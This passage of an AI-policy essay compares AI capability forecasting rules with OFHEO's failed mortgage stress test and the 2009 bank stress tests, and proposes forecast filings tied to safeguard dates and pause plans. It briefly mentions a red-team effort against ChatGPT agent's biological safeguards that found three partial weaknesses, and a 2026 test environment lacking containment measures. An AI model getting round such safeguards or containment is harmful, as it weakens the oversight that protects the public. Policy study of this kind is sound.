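The test counted only mortgages that the companies already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so even a perfect estimate of losses on the loans held in 2005 would have missed most of the 2008 defaults. Congress's auditors had advised against including future loans because the necessary assumptions were "inherently speculative". Critics make the same complaint about forecasts of AI capabilities. Leaving out future loans made the test look more solid but excluded the loans that did the most damage. A regulator that tested only released AI models would make a similar mistake.

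Openness caused a different problem. The law required OFHEO to describe the test in enough detail for anyone to repeat it, and OFHEO published every equation and parameter. This made the test slow to change and let the companies take on risks they could see the model captured poorly. Frame and colleagues think publication turned the test into a "compliance exercise" and weakened the companies' reasons to invest in their own risk management. This is their judgement of the incentives; they did not measure how much effort the companies diverted.

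OFHEO was also politically weak. Congress set its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Staff who had finally got a rule through had little reason to reopen it.

A formula for AI would go out of date much faster. Suppose a rule is based on time horizons doubling every seven months, but they actually double every four. After two years, models could complete tasks about six times as long as predicted. That error would be slightly larger than the fourfold to fivefold error in OFHEO's default forecasts.

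### Tests that made banks raise capital

In 2009, American regulators had more success with a stress test of the country's 19 largest banks. They told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Frame and colleagues report that most observers found the exercise credible and thought it had reduced uncertainty about the banks. They consider it critical that the Treasury had offered capital to any bank that could not raise enough from investors.

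The Federal Reserve then made the tests annual. When Frame and colleagues wrote in 2015, a large bank had to show that its core capital would stay above 5% through nine quarters of bad conditions. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had also faced a capital requirement, but theirs was too low to make them act. The 2009 test changed how much capital banks held. That does not prove its loss forecasts were accurate, since a bank with more capital is safer even if the forecast behind the order was wrong.

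A stress test is a check of what would happen if conditions became bad, and it doesn't require predicting when they will. An AI regulator could ask a developer to show what it would do if it reached the next danger level on the 10th-percentile date in its forecast. The answer would be useful even if the developer reached that level years later, and the regulator would not have to decide whether the median forecast was right. As with the banks, though, the regulator would need a remedy for developers that failed, such as lending them security staff or ordering them to pause the riskiest work.

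### What forecasting costs

The claim that forecasting takes experts away from more useful work is harder to test. The EU Code gives no figure for the cost of preparing a timeline estimate. OpenAI's 2026 accounts of its safeguards give a figure for monitoring but none for forecasting.

Two older exercises could help estimate how much staff time forecasting would take. Insurers in the EU have to assess their own future risks and capital needs, and some central banks have asked banks to estimate their losses under different climate scenarios. In both cases staff have to write about conditions that may never arise. Measuring the hours they spend would give a better basis for an estimate than the invented figures used earlier, which came to about one full-time employee per developer. The measured hours would still need adjusting, because insurers can draw on long records of past claims and an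 AI developer has no such record for a capability that no model yet has.

Forecasting may take time away from testing safeguards. FAR.AI, a safety research group, spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards and found three partial weaknesses. If one forecast update takes two people three weeks, as in the earlier example, it uses about 240 hours, enough for six efforts of that size. The same people may not be able to do both jobs, and OpenAI needed some forecasting to know that it should test these safeguards. But a regulator that asked for longer reports twice a year and didn't use them would waste time that developers could spend finding real flaws.

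Forecasting's cost looks small next to the cost of the safeguards. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from securing its systems in 2026. If a forecast led a company to spread such work over several months instead of pausing training for it, the saving could easily exceed one employee's salary. No published case yet shows that a required forecast has led a company to schedule security work this way.

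### What separated useful warnings from harmful ones

OpenAI's biology warning was useful largely because the company had linked the High level to particular safeguards and had people working on them before any model reached it. By contrast, the mortgage test's result required no action as long as the companies passed. A forecast filing should therefore list the expected date of each danger level beside the date its safeguard will be ready.

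For the hypothetical developer, this would immediately show that its nine-month safeguard could easily be late. The filing should also state what the developer will do if the capability level is reached before the safeguard is ready. The developer might promise to stop all work with the model outside isolated systems, as OpenAI did with Astra, and test now whether it can do so within a day.

The mortgage test stayed the same while borrowers changed. To avoid the same problem, a developer should have to redo its forecast when a result falls outside the forecast's stated range, without waiting for the annual review. Officials should be able to change their questions just as quickly. They can publish the events to be forecast and the rules for deciding whether those events happened, but let companies choose their forecasting methods, so that no company can meet the requirement by feeding numbers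 into an old formula.

A forecast that a risk is far off must never count as permission to relax, and neither should a record like Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's 24 passes. Developers' basic duties to test, monitor and contain models should stay the same whatever the forecast. OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 lacked these basic measures rather than a forecast.

Finally, the forecast should go to a body that can act on it and whose budget does not depend on the companies' goodwill. OFHEO had neither the tools nor the political standing to challenge the companies it supervised. The AI Office has stronger legal powers, but it would still need enough technical staff to notice that a safeguard due in October is too late for a model that might arrive in May.
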